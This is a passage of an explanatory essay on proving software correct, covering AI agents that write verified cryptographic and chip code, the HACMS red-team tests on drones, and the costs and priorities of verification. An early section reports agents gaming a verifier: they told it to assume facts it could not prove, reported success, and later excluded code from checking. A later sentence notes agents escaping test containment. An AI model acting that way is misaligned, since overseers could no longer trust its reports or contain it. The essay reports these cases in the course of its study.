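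|---|---|---|
| Standard hash functions, AES encryption, X25519 key exchange | It computes the intended function | Published test values |
| Encryption and signatures designed to resist quantum computers | It has no run-time errors | Published test values |
| Programs for encrypted connections (TLS, IPsec, SSH) | It has no run-time errors | Connections to independent software |

"No run-time errors" means no arithmetic overflow, no out-of-bounds array access and no reading of uninitialized data. This covers much of memory safety, which is valuable, but it doesn't show that a connection is secure. In the SSH program, an agent swapped two inputs in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof still passed, and the error appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, a standard implementation. Test values exposed an encryption routine that was correct only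 for its smallest setting.

The agents also tried to get around the verifier. In an early version of one routine, an agent told the verifier to assume the facts it couldn't prove, and then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began excluding code from verification. He couldn't ban exclusions entirely because some code, such as network connection handling, has to stay outside the proof. He therefore relied on written instructions and human review. These are weaker than a proof-only restriction, under which the checker would have to reject such evasions.

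Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less work than comparable verification by hand. He calls the comparison illustrative, and it rests on one case, in which supervision took about six hours for an encryption scheme that took a junior developer about six weeks.

### From application code to a chip design

The most ambitious project combines software with hardware. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports that he directed five long-running Claude agents for five weeks, using ordinary consumer subscriptions. In about seven days, the agents built a verified compiler, a small system for running several tasks at once, and a chip design that includes a processor. They spent much of the remaining time on formal mathematics. Hickey submitted the chip design to Tiny Tapeout, which manufactures many small designs together.

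Hickey's *Salt method* begins with him describing a goal in English. The agents question him about gaps and contradictions in the description, and his answers become written requirements. The agents then produce a program, a specification, a proof, a set of tests and a simpler restatement of the specification. Lean's kernel checks that the restatement follows from the original specification, so it can be weaker than what the agents proved but never stronger. Hickey reads the statements but never the proofs. A second agent confirms each result, and the agents keep a permanent log of mistakes, which had reached number 256 after two weeks.

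Hickey's results show what one person can now do, but he is a specialist in formal methods who taught at Caltech and built his own proof system, and he doesn't claim that others would get the same results. He worked for at least 37 hours over about the last five days, while the agents generated 376 *tokens* (word fragments) for every line of Lean they added. That figure also counts the agents' prose and design work, and Hickey warns against extrapolating it to the rest of the project's Lean code. He measured how much verification added to the cost, but withdrew the result when another run changed it by a factor of 52.

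Most of the chip is unproved. In the August submission, 288 of the 902 flip-flops (circuit elements that each store one bit) came from designs that Lean's kernel had checked. Agents wrote the circuits for the other 614 directly. The checked parts are units for arithmetic and for moving data, and do not include the processor core. In the revised design that Hickey finally submitted, about 13 percent of the logic cells can be traced to the checked designs.

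Lean's kernel also checks only the first of the steps from the specification to the physical layout. For later steps, Hickey used a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a logical formula can be made true, to search for an input on which two circuits' outputs differ. If there is none, the circuits are equivalent. This check covers every input, as a proof does, but it adds the solver and the software that prepares its formulas to the trusted base. Finally, the chip is untested because it doesn't exist yet. The manufacturer expects to deliver it in May 2027.

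### Programs that do several things at once

Nearly all these results concern *sequential* programs, which do one thing at a time. In a *concurrent* program, several threads of work run at once and share data. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter set at 5. If both read the 5 before either writes its answer, both write 6 and one addition is lost. Two threads of only ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and a proof has to cover them all.

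Vero has almost no concurrent code, because existing proofs about such code were difficult to move into Lean. *VerusWeave* (Ribeiro, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first benchmark devoted to concurrent code for Verus, a verifier for Rust. The researchers removed parts of the proofs from four open-source projects and gave four agent systems, all running GPT-5.6 Luna at medium effort, 20 minutes to restore them. The agents repaired 75 to 85 percent of the 75 single gaps, but only 29 to 47 percent of the 17 modules that had lost all the selected proofs. This task is easier than Vero's because people had already written the code and specifications. The original proofs were also public, so the model may have seen them in training.

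Other groups have started on harder versions of the problem. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) applies general coding agents to proofs about concurrent programs, which earlier AI provers did not cover. In *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI write both code and proofs for distributed systems, which run across several computers. They report programs up to three times faster than published verified ones.

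An AI that receives a good specification can therefore prove properties of a single function almost routinely. Proofs about whole systems are not routine, and for concurrent systems there is little evidence either way. Operating systems and databases, whose failure would do the most damage, are both large and concurrent, so there is the least evidence that agents can verify them.

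## How much protection has proved software given in practice?

Long before AI agents could write proofs, human experts verified a small operating-system kernel, a C compiler and several cryptographic libraries. People have used some of this software for years, and others have tried hard to break it. The verified parts held up very well, better than the systems around them.

### The HACMS aircraft

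The hardest test came from DARPA, the US military's research agency, in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). DARPA hired professional penetration testers, called the Red Team, to attack several vehicles before and after engineers rebuilt the vehicles' software. The two aircraft among them were a commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

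Under the rules described in *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the attackers could know everything about the design, including the source code, but couldn't physically touch the vehicles. DARPA concentrated on remote attacks because an attacker can use them against many vehicles at once. DARPA also assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

The Red Team connected to the original quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the original helicopter was compromised within an hour because of configuration and memory errors involving third-party components. The attackers could then have crashed it or flown it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*.

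The engineers didn't try to verify everything on board. Each aircraft has a flight computer, which reads the sensors and drives the controls, and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. They installed seL4, a verified *microkernel*, on the mission computer. A microkernel is the core of an operating system, made as small as possible. seL4 is about 10,000 lines of C. It divides the machine into compartments and controls which of them may exchange messages.

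A program on seL4 can reach something outside its own compartment only if it holds a *capability*, a reference with access rights that the kernel stores and the program can't forge. The proofs show that the kernel's C code does what its specification describes, and that no component can gain authority or change data beyond what the access policy allows.

The engineers then arranged the compartments on the quadcopter's mission computer so that isolation did most of the work:

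1. A radio component receives a message from outside.
2. A small cryptographic component checks that the message comes from the authorized ground station, and drops it otherwise.
3. Only the cryptographic component can pass commands on towards the flight computer.
4. The camera software, its drivers and the Wi-Fi link run on Linux inside a separate compartment. They can send image data to the ground through the cryptographic component, but they can't read its memory or reach the flight computer directly.

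An attacker who takes over Linux therefore controls the camera but cannot reach the motors. Nobody has to prove anything about Linux, which is far too large to verify. But the cryptographic component and the configuration must both be correct. The configuration involves tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and the engineers used software that generates the settings along with proofs that they match the intended architecture.

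The Red Team's access grew as the programme went on:

| Stage | What the attackers had | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Original aircraft | Six weeks with the vehicles, documents and source code | They took control of both |
| Phase 1, quadcopter | Six weeks, all source code, attacks by radio only | They found no way in |
| Phase 2, both aircraft | The same, plus administrator rights inside the Linux compartment | They could wreck the camera software but not leave the compartment or disturb the flight |
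| Final helicopter flight, February 2017 | An infected USB device and malicious camera software on board | They compromised some subsystems, and the helicopter flew its course safely |

In one Phase 2 test, the Red Team attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying. A safety pilot was on board for the final helicopter flight but never touched the controls.

These results still left some attacks open. Anyone can jam a radio link, so Cofer and colleagues required only that the aircraft react sensibly when contact fails. They also assumed that an authorized user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft. An attacker with the operator's credentials could therefore crash the helicopter even though every theorem still held.

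It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter had no security, so ordinary encryption would have stopped the simplest hijacking. Besides installing the verified kernel, the engineers added authentication, divided up the software and rewrote much of it in Ivory, a language that rules out most memory errors. The published accounts describe no trial of the same design on an unverified kernel. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such proofs, and relied on the mission computer to protect it.

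The best evidence for the proofs comes from Phase 2, in which professionals with the source code, six weeks and full control of a neighbouring compartment failed to get past seL4. An unverified kernel might have survived too, but its designers would have had much less reason to expect it. The Red Team concluded that the aircraft resisted "most forms of attack", and Klein, Andronick and colleagues state in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that the tests don't prove security. Air & Space Forces Magazine therefore went too far when it called the resulting quadcopter software "unhackable".

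Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter, so a company can build on a verified kernel without employing many verification experts. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 is used across a wide range of sectors* lists uses in cars, aerospace, infrastructure and secure communications, and DARPA has since announced that the US Air Force will use formal methods in its MQ-9 Reaper drone programme. But a list of users doesn't show whether their systems have withstood attacks. The method has also spread slowly, and most software has no such proofs. Donaldson (2026), who worked on formal methods for twelve years before turning to randomized testing, describes seL4 and the CompCert compiler as "islands of success" in a field with very limited practical effect.

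### Where verified software has failed

CompCert, a verified compiler, allows a cleaner comparison than HACMS because researchers ran the same tests on it and on unverified compilers. A compiler translates source code into machine instructions, so a faulty one can break a correct program. CompCert comes with a proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source code specifies.

John Regehr and his colleagues built Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated C programs. In 2011 they reported 325 bugs in C compilers. According to Fisher and colleagues, the few in CompCert were in its front end, which was unverified at the time, and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, Regehr's team had found no bugs in CompCert's proved middle stages, which transform and optimize the program. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle stages.

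Later experience fits this pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the compiler's known problems and finds none in the verified parts. Two were in the front end's rules for interpreting C, a few concerned the meaning of machine instructions, and most were in the last step, which expands and prints the instructions.

Distributed systems have more unproved code around the proved part. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. Eleven were in the code connecting the proved part to the network and the operating system, five were in specifications or verification tools, and none were in the proved protocols.

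Cryptographic code has the longest record of everyday use. HACL* is a verified library whose code runs in Firefox and Linux. *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), written by one of the library's creators, reports that in nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. More often, users found bugs in the *stubs*, small pieces of handwritten C that adapt the library to particular machines. The stubs make up about 1 percent of the code (1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 generated lines) but contained most of the reported bugs, which is roughly what one would hope for if the proofs work.

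The record of libcrux, a newer library from Bhargavan's company Cryspen, is in dispute. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a companion library, nine of them in unverified code. In one of them, the code handled the byte order of numbers differently on different machines, which caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In another, a counter could overflow and reuse a value that must never occur twice.

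Kobeissi places the other four within the verified part. Three were errors in the specifications of two new encryption and signature standards, including a wrong constant and a missing step. The fourth was a false proof about how the software converts data into bytes. Bhargavan had written in February that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026), from Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, rejects that claim.

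Part of the disagreement is over whether an error in a specification counts as a bug in verified code. It doesn't if "verified code" means only the program that runs, but the error still leaves users with less assurance than the word "verified" suggests. If a specification contains the wrong constant, for example, either the program matches it and is also wrong, or the program is right and nobody can have proved that it matches.

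Kobeissi found the same kinds of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but the two projects managed them very differently, both in how clearly they documented what was proved and in whether they reran the proofs after each change. His second paper, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026), examines an earlier step, the translation of libcrux's Rust program into another language. The libcrux proofs concern this translation, which a tool produces in 35 phases, and he identifies ways it can differ from the original.

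Sorted by place, the reported bugs look like this:

| Software | In the proved program | In the specification, proof or proof tools | In unverified surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert compiler | None | A few, in the models of machine instructions | Most, especially in printing the final instructions |
| Three distributed systems | None | 5 | 11 |
| HACL* | None reported | 2 | Most |
| libcrux and its companion | None, apart from the disputed errors in the next column | 4 | 9 |

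The first column is impressive, but it partly follows from the definition. If a proof is valid and its assumptions hold, any remaining fault must be somewhere else. Empirically, errors in the proofs themselves are rare, and the surrounding code keeps producing ordinary bugs.

The table omits hardware because these studies mostly looked at software. The seL4 proofs assume that the processor behaves as the model describes. Klein and colleagues list what their model leaves out, including memory caches, machine start-up and how long operations take. A program can leak a secret through timing while computing every answer correctly. The Spectre attacks, which researchers disclosed in 2018, exploit processors in this way, and a proof that doesn't cover timing can't rule them out. Philipp, whose agents wrote the verified security software described earlier, measured timing instead, which catches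 some leaks but can't guarantee that there are no others.

A list of failures also omits the bugs that verification removed before anyone used the code. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes an AI agent trying to verify a routine that outputs pseudo-random bytes over several calls. If a call began partway through an eight-byte block, the routine wrote later bytes over earlier ones. A program that requested all its output in one call would never have triggered the error, but two new encryption standards use several calls. The proof failed on the mid-block case, and the agent drafted a bug report with a one-line fix. Nobody can count how many errors proofs have prevented in this way, because such errors are rarely reported publicly.

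### What share of breaches could proofs stop?

Memory errors make up about 70 percent of serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ codebases, and estimates of what proofs could prevent often start from that figure. A proof of memory safety rules out all such errors in the code it covers. But languages such as Rust do the same for most code with much less work, so the full 70 percent overstates what proofs add. Proofs add more where programmers have to bypass the language's protections, and against logic errors such as a missing permission check.

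The 70 percent figure refers to vulnerabilities, not breaches. Attackers never use most vulnerabilities, and many breaches don't require one. Fisher and colleagues cite an IBM count of about 8,000 vulnerabilities reported in 2012, about 42 percent of which had a publicly available method of attack.

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* breaks down breaches by how intruders first got in. Its figures exclude breaches that began with staff mistakes, such as leaving a database open to the internet, so each method's share of all breaches would be somewhat lower.

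| Route | Share of breaches | Could a proof have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 22% | Rarely, since the system correctly accepts a valid login |
| An exploited software vulnerability | 20% | Yes, if the proof covers the flaw |
| Phishing (deceiving staff by email or message) | 16% | Rarely |
| Misconfiguration | Not counted here | Sometimes, if someone has specified the correct settings |
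| A supplier or other third party | 30%, overlapping with the rows above | Partly, if the system isolates the supplier's component |

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated intrusions in 2024 and found that 33 percent of those with an established cause began with an exploited vulnerability. So even if every program in use had had a complete and correct proof, that would have removed the attackers' initial way in for only roughly a fifth to a third of breaches.

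Attackers choose vulnerabilities that are exposed and easy to use, and a forgotten permission check on a company's remote-access gateway may be more useful to them than a subtle memory error. Multiplying 70 percent by 20 percent to estimate that memory safety would prevent 14 percent of breaches would be right only if attackers picked vulnerabilities at random.

Klein and colleagues argue that proof could provide much more protection, eliminating almost all known classes of software attack and leaving only methods too expensive for anyone but well-funded states. They exclude phishing and similar attacks that exploit human weaknesses, which Verizon's figures show is a large exception.

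In the earlier example of fifty serious AI incidents, each with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, removing a fifth of that risk raises the chance of getting through all fifty from 36 to about 45 percent. Removing a third raises it to about 51 percent. Either improvement would be well worth having, but both results are far below the 90 percent that a tenfold reduction would bring. Both figures also depend on perfect coverage and on attackers not switching to another route.

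This calculation could be too pessimistic because Verizon and Mandiant mostly count ordinary crime and espionage against organizations of all kinds. Catastrophic attacks might rely more on software flaws, particularly since AI systems now find exploitable vulnerabilities themselves. If so, proofs would protect against a larger share of those attacks than of today's breaches.

The other reason is that a proof can limit the damage after an intruder gets in, which a count of entry routes ignores. In HACMS, the malicious camera software, which represented a compromised supplier, ran on the helicopter but couldn't reach the flight controls. This works when designers can say beforehand which components must never influence which others. They can do so for an aircraft, where a camera never needs to steer. But office employees need to read and change the files an intruder wants, and a stolen login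 gives the intruder the same access.

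## What would it cost to prove the world's critical software, and what should come first?

Very few systems run on a proved kernel like the helicopter's, mainly because proofs have taken so much skilled labour. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives figures for the 2009 version of the seL4 kernel, which had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The seL4 team verified 7,500 lines of the C, leaving out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine, and wrote 200,000 lines of proof by hand. The proof took about 20 person-years, and the whole kernel, including design and programming, took about 25. Kleppmann (2025) calculates in *Prediction* that the proof took 23 lines and half a working day for every line of code.

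Part of this effort went into new research and tools, because the project was the first of its kind. The team thinks it could repeat the whole project in under 10 person-years. The work also exposed 144 bugs in the C code, after testing and student projects had found 16.

The small seL4 kernel cost less than $400 per line to design, program and prove, according to *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post from the seL4 team. That excludes the tools and proof libraries the team had to build only once. seL4 cost two to three times as much as Pistachio, a good kernel that similar people had written a few years earlier without proofs. Green Hills, a commercial supplier, estimated about $1,000 per line for designing, testing and certifying its own high-assurance kernel by traditional methods.

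Linux has about 40 million lines, so proving it at $400 per line would cost $16 billion. Nobody knows how much code the world runs, and guesses range from hundreds of billions of lines to trillions. Proving 500 billion lines would cost $200 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

Both sums assume that the cost per line stays constant as programs grow, but it probably rises. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* combines three findings, based largely on seL4: effort is proportional to the length of the proof, proof length to the square of the specification's size, and specification size to the amount of code. If all three hold, a program ten times as long takes a hundred times the work. Linux is about 4,000 times as long as seL4, so even if seL4 had taken only 8 person-years, Linux would take 8 × 4,000², or 128 million person-years.

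That number is a rough extrapolation from small programs to one thousands of times larger. It also treats Linux as a single block. If engineers could split a million lines into 100 parts of 10,000 lines that couldn't interfere with each other, proving all the parts would take 800 person-years on the same assumptions, compared with 80,000 for the whole. Real parts interact, so the saving would be smaller, but it is a strong reason to prove the software that keeps parts separate before proving the parts.

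The choice of programming language also affects how much effort verification takes. The seL4 team designed a language called Cogent, whose compiler produces C code together with a proof that the C is correct. When the team used Cogent to verify two operations of a file system, the effort fell from 1.4 to 0.6 person-years per thousand lines. However, the Cogent file systems used about twice as much processor time as handwritten ones.

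### How much AI might charge

A rough calculation shows how far AI could lower these figures:

1. seL4 needed about 20 lines of proof per line of code.
2. In the chip project described earlier, Hickey's agents generated 376 tokens per line of Lean.
3. Each line of code would therefore need about 7,520 tokens, which cost $0.15 at $20 per million tokens.

At that rate, Linux would cost $6 million and all the world's software $75 billion. But these estimates rest on weak inputs. Hickey warns against extrapolating his figure even to the rest of his own Lean code, and the 20-line figure comes from people writing in a different proof language.

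The $20 is probably too low as well, because AI companies also charge for what a model reads, and agents read far more than they write. For example, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, recently had agents running Anthropic's Fable model translate all 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the agents wrote 690 million tokens. They also read 5.9 billion tokens at the normal rate and 72 billion stored tokens at a discount. An outside customer would have paid $165,000, or about $239 per million tokens written.

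If agents writing proofs read as much as Bun's did, proving a line of code would cost about $1.80 instead of $0.15. The estimate should also allow for failed attempts and harder code, because agents still fail on many whole repositories and have barely started on concurrent programs. The table uses a factor of 100 for this, which is a guess.

| Assumption | Per line of code | Linux | 500 billion lines |
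|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work, as for seL4 | $400 | $16 billion | $200 trillion |
| AI, at $20 per million tokens written | $0.15 | $6 million | $75 billion |
| The same, times 100 | $15 | $600 million | $7.5 trillion |
| AI, at what Bun's agents cost per token written | $1.80 | $72 million | $900 billion |
| The same, times 100 | $180 | $7.2 billion | $90 trillion |

The AI estimates differ by a factor of 1,200, and the highest is almost half the human cost. They also assume a constant cost per line. If effort grows with the square of the size, the $6 million estimate for Linux becomes about $24 billion. The estimates are therefore too uncertain to show whether anyone could afford to prove Linux. They are more useful for small programs. Proving a 10,000-line kernel would cost between $1,500 and $1.8 million, and many governments and companies could afford even the higher figure.

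The HighVoltage project should provide better evidence, because it takes on code that people wrote without proof in mind. Galois, a formal verification company, is working with the AI company Math, Inc. on about 1,200 lines of Linux that perform the WireGuard handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up an encrypted connection. Galois is using established tools for verifying C, while Math, Inc. attempts the same proof in Lean. Galois' *High Voltage* promises either a proof that the code is memory-safe and follows the protocol, or a detailed account of what went wrong. The companies hope to finish in days or weeks. A successful proof would cover only 0.003 percent of Linux, but it would replace some of the guesses above with a measurement.

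### What tokens can't buy

Even if proofs were free, most legacy software would remain unproved, because somebody has to establish what the old code is supposed to do, and the people who wrote it may have left long ago. Banks and governments still depend on programs in COBOL, an old business language that is notoriously hard to read. Suppose a bank's program rounds certain interest payments down. An AI can describe that behaviour exactly, but it can't tell from the code whether the rounding is a mistake from 1985 or a term in a contract. Someone who knows the business must decide, and a large program may require thousands of such decisions.

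Memory safety avoids most of this difficulty. No program should read outside its own memory, whatever its purpose, so engineers can apply much the same specification everywhere. But specifications that would rule out logic errors take considerable investigation to work out.

A proof also requires *formal semantics*, a mathematically exact account of what every statement in the programming language does. COBOL has no complete formal semantics. Every supplier added its own extensions, and researchers who tried to formalize the language in the 1990s said their work applied to 40 percent of it. C is better defined, but its standard deliberately leaves some cases undefined, including what happens when a signed integer grows too large.

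Hardware specifications have similar gaps. In a call for cybersecurity proposals that ARIA published in May 2026, Ammann points out that manufacturers usually describe processor instructions only in prose, over hundreds of pages, and that ambiguities surface when two chips behave differently. Researchers still disagree about how to model memory that several processors share. AI may write semantics faster, but somebody must test them against real compilers and chips, because a proof based on the wrong semantics doesn't establish how the real machine behaves.

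Proofs also have to be maintained as software changes. Donaldson recounts that when the seL4 team added one feature, a new kind of capability for replying to messages, it needed about a person-year to update the proofs. With automatic verifiers, a proof can fail even after an unrelated edit, such as renaming a variable. This happened often enough in one verified system at Amazon to delay releases.

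The computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted this trouble in 1979, arguing that verifying a changed program might be as hard as verifying the original. Donaldson thinks AI could weaken their argument considerably, because language models are getting good at repairing proofs. This is plausible, since the checker identifies exactly which proof broke. AI helps less when a new feature changes what the program is meant to do, because a person then has to revise the specification too.

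A proved program is useful only if people adopt it. A research team spent ten years on miTLS, a verified implementation of the protocol that protects web connections, but most developers stayed with the unverified OpenSSL. Applications call the two libraries in different ways, so switching would have meant rewriting the applications. Firefox did adopt code from the verified HACL* library, but its developers first had to deal with generated code that didn't match their programming style.

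Maintainers of open-source software may reasonably refuse thousands of lines of proof that they didn't write and can't repair. They would bear most of the burden while every user shared the benefit, so each user has a reason to let somebody else pay. Many projects also have almost nobody to do the work. Dnsmasq, which helps devices find addresses on a network, had one main maintainer in 2017, when researchers disclosed serious memory errors in it.

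Dnsmasq also runs inside home routers. A verified version would protect a router only after the manufacturer built an update and the owner installed it, and some manufacturers stopped supporting their older models years ago. Water companies and hospitals are slow to install even urgent security fixes because a faulty update can shut them down. Cheap proofs don't shorten these delays, and replacing equipment that no longer receives updates costs far more than the tokens needed to produce the proofs.

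### Weaker steps that cost less

If proofs are this hard to spread, defenders might do better to spend the money on something weaker, such as having AI find and patch vulnerabilities one by one. A rough model puts the median cost of doing this for open-source software at $1.9 billion, with a 90 percent range from $31 million to $168 billion. It leaves out human supervisors and reviewers, so the real cost is probably higher. Ammann (2026), in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, supports patching but considers it a treadmill. Each patch closes one hole, and organizations already have a backlog of patches they haven't installed.

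Translating old code into a memory-safe language removes a whole class of errors. In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose that the US government fund a nonprofit to translate 100 million lines of widely used open-source code into Rust before 2030. Their budget is about $100 million, or $1 per line. Since most serious vulnerabilities in large C and C++ codebases are memory errors, they expect to save $2 billion in incidents and repairs. Their assumptions produce that figure only if the original code contains about 100,000 vulnerabilities, or one per thousand lines.

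Most of the budget goes to people:

| Item | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| 43 staff, including 15 Rust engineers to check translations | $69.9 million |
| Payments to maintainers of open-source software | $10 million |
| Rent, insurance and other overheads | $8.25 million |
| AI services | $5 million |
| Outside attackers and rewards for finding bugs | $5 million |

The $5 million for AI comes to 5 cents per line. Bun's translation cost 31 cents per line, and at that price 100 million lines would cost $31 million. The staffing is also tight. Fifteen engineers working for five years would each have to validate over a million lines a year, or more than 5,000 every working day. Nobody can read code carefully at that speed, so most of the checking would have to be automatic. Bradley and Sastry plan for this with testing software that compares each translation with the original.

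Bun shows how well such checking can work under good conditions. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the resulting 600-line guide on three of the 1,448 files. Next, 64 agents translated the rest in about two days, with two AI reviewers criticizing each change. The result didn't compile, so the agents worked through some 16,000 compiler errors and then fixed the code until it passed Bun's large test suite. The whole job took 11 days. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, working on nothing else.

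Rust's compiler was in effect a checker here, since it rejects ordinary code that could misuse memory. Only the tests checked whether the new program behaves like the old one, and many old libraries have poor tests. Bun had good tests and an owner who wanted the change and knew the code. Bradley and Sastry would look for libraries with enough tests, but they particularly want those with few maintainers, which are less likely to have good tests or such an owner.

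DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) is meant to automate this translation, and one of its projects aims to prove the translations correct. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*, by Barrett-Wilt, describes a $5 million award to four universities for this work. The researchers first have to build formal models of both C and Rust. Alvin Cheung, one of the project's leaders, calls translation between the two "a complex and unsolved problem", although his group has made similar methods work in narrower fields.

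For most old code, a tested translation into Rust looks like a better use of money than proof. It doesn't guarantee that the code is free of logic errors, but at about $1 per line it could cover far more software by 2030. It also makes later proofs easier, because the compiler has already ruled out most memory errors. Proofs are worth the extra effort for the small amount of code where a single mistake of any kind would be very damaging.

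### Choosing what to prove

Ammann's call explains how to identify such code. ARIA wants components at a choke-point, where one proof protects the many systems behind it, and components that many other programs reuse. Applicants must be able to state a meaningful security property and have a realistic plan for getting people to use the result.

The call offered £20 million. Each team would spend six weeks building and proving something, an independent Red Team would attack it for a week, and the eighth week would be for reviewing the results and choosing a harder target. Teams must publish their specifications and proofs so that outsiders can inspect their claims. According to Ammann, ARIA is now funding eight projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

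*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests some open-source targets with fewer than 200,000 lines. At $0.15 to $180 per line, the lowest and highest AI rates above, they would cost:

| Program | What it does | Lines | Possible AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | Separates customers' programs in Amazon's cloud | 50,000 | $7,500 to $9 million |
| zlib | Compresses data in Linux and many devices | 55,000 | $8,000 to $10 million |
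| libcurl | Transfers data in billions of devices | 149,000 | $22,000 to $27 million |
| KVM | Separates virtual machines in several large clouds | 150,000 | $23,000 to $27 million |
| SQLite | Stores data in phones and browsers | 156,000 | $23,000 to $28 million |

The essay's estimate is less optimistic. It assumes that effort grows with the square of program size and predicts that AI will make verification 3 to 10 times faster. Even with a tenfold speedup, verifying KVM would take about 450 person-years. Philipp's 20- to 40-fold saving suggests that this estimate is too pessimistic, although that figure comes from a single small case.

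The benefits could easily justify either cost. Ammann's call estimates that a robust solution to purely technical attacks would be worth £1 trillion a year or more. It assumes that cyberattacks cost several trillion pounds worldwide, and that 30 to 40 percent of this comes from attacks that don't rely on deceiving people or compromising a supplier. The total is extrapolated from an old estimate, and the share is generous given the lower Verizon and Mandiant figures for exploited vulnerabilities. But even a thousandth of the claimed benefit would be £1 billion a year, while proving all five programs would cost about $100 million at the highest rate in the table. For programs of this size, upkeep and adoption are the harder problems.

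**Kernels and hypervisors** should come early because they keep the other software on a computer separate. A *hypervisor* runs several virtual machines on one physical computer, so a cloud company's customers can share hardware without seeing each other's data. If the hypervisor is sound, an attacker who takes over one customer's virtual machine gains no advantage in attacking the others, just as the Red Team gained nothing from wrecking the helicopter's camera software.

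Engineers don't have to verify all of a hypervisor's code either. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) split KVM into a small core and a larger set of services whose correctness the proof doesn't rely on. By verifying only the core, they proved security properties of the whole hypervisor, even on multiprocessor machines.

Amazon has gone further and put a verified component into commercial service. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) announced software that keeps virtual machines separate on Amazon's new Graviton5 processors. AWS, the company's cloud division, has since made it available on every type of virtual machine that uses those processors. Amazon wrote the software and owns the computers, so it didn't have to persuade an outside maintainer or wait for customers to replace their equipment. Large cloud companies are therefore the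 easiest place to introduce proofs, though much of the world's most vulnerable software runs elsewhere.

**A verified firewall** suits equipment whose software nobody can rewrite. A firewall controls which traffic passes between a network and the outside world. A water company could install one in front of a twenty-year-old pump controller without changing the controller. Its specification could be fairly short, for example that only messages from approved machines and in an approved form reach the controller.

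ARIA's call is broader than the firewall Dalrymple had in mind. It covers components that protect network boundaries and remote access and that operators can add to existing systems. One suggested project would verify the software that determines which devices may join a WireGuard network and what each may reach, including after an administrator removes a device. Another would verify the server side of SSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely.

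A firewall can still pass on a harmful order from an approved machine that an attacker has taken over. Operators can reduce this risk by having the firewall limit what orders may contain, say by refusing any pump speed above a fixed maximum. But they need to know every order the plant legitimately uses, including those it uses only in an emergency.

**Cryptography and parsers** come next. Standards bodies publish exact descriptions of cryptographic algorithms, which makes specifications unusually easy to write, and verified libraries already exist. A *parser* works out the structure of incoming data, such as an image or a network message. Attackers can choose that data, and Bradley and Sastry list parsers among the code behind some of the worst past vulnerabilities. Many parsers are short and don't need access to the rest of the system, so a proof of memory safety covers much of what matters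 for their security.

**AI developers' own systems** have a special claim to priority. How the arrival of advanced AI goes depends more on whether attackers can steal the most capable models, and whether AI agents can escape the systems meant to hold them, than on the total number of breaches. The software above would come first if the only goal were fewer breaches. During 2026, AI agents got out of test environments meant to contain them. A verified isolation layer could have closed any escape route through a flaw in that layer's code, but not one that people had left open by mistake.

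Only a few companies run the most advanced models, so adoption would be easier than with open-source libraries. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities intended to protect models from the most capable governments. The facilities would divide their systems into strictly separate zones, use links that physically carry data in only one direction, and formally verify the protocols the zones use to communicate. The design limits connections and keeps the software fixed. Those restrictions would inconvenience the developer, but fixed software would keep a proof valid for longer.

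For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. Formal verification of security properties came ninth by importance, below sharing information about incidents, controlling what AI agents may do, and protecting models with special hardware. It isn't among the six most cost-effective measures either. This is a small group's judgement, and proofs could strengthen some of the higher-ranked measures, for instance by showing that agents can't bypass a permission system.

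Keystone, a project ARIA funds, will test how much can be proved here. Donaldson is working with colleagues at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. This software has an unusually clear specification for its size, because a language model calculates its next token by a fixed mathematical function of its parameters and the preceding text. The team wants to prove that fast software computes the same function as a simple, slow version.

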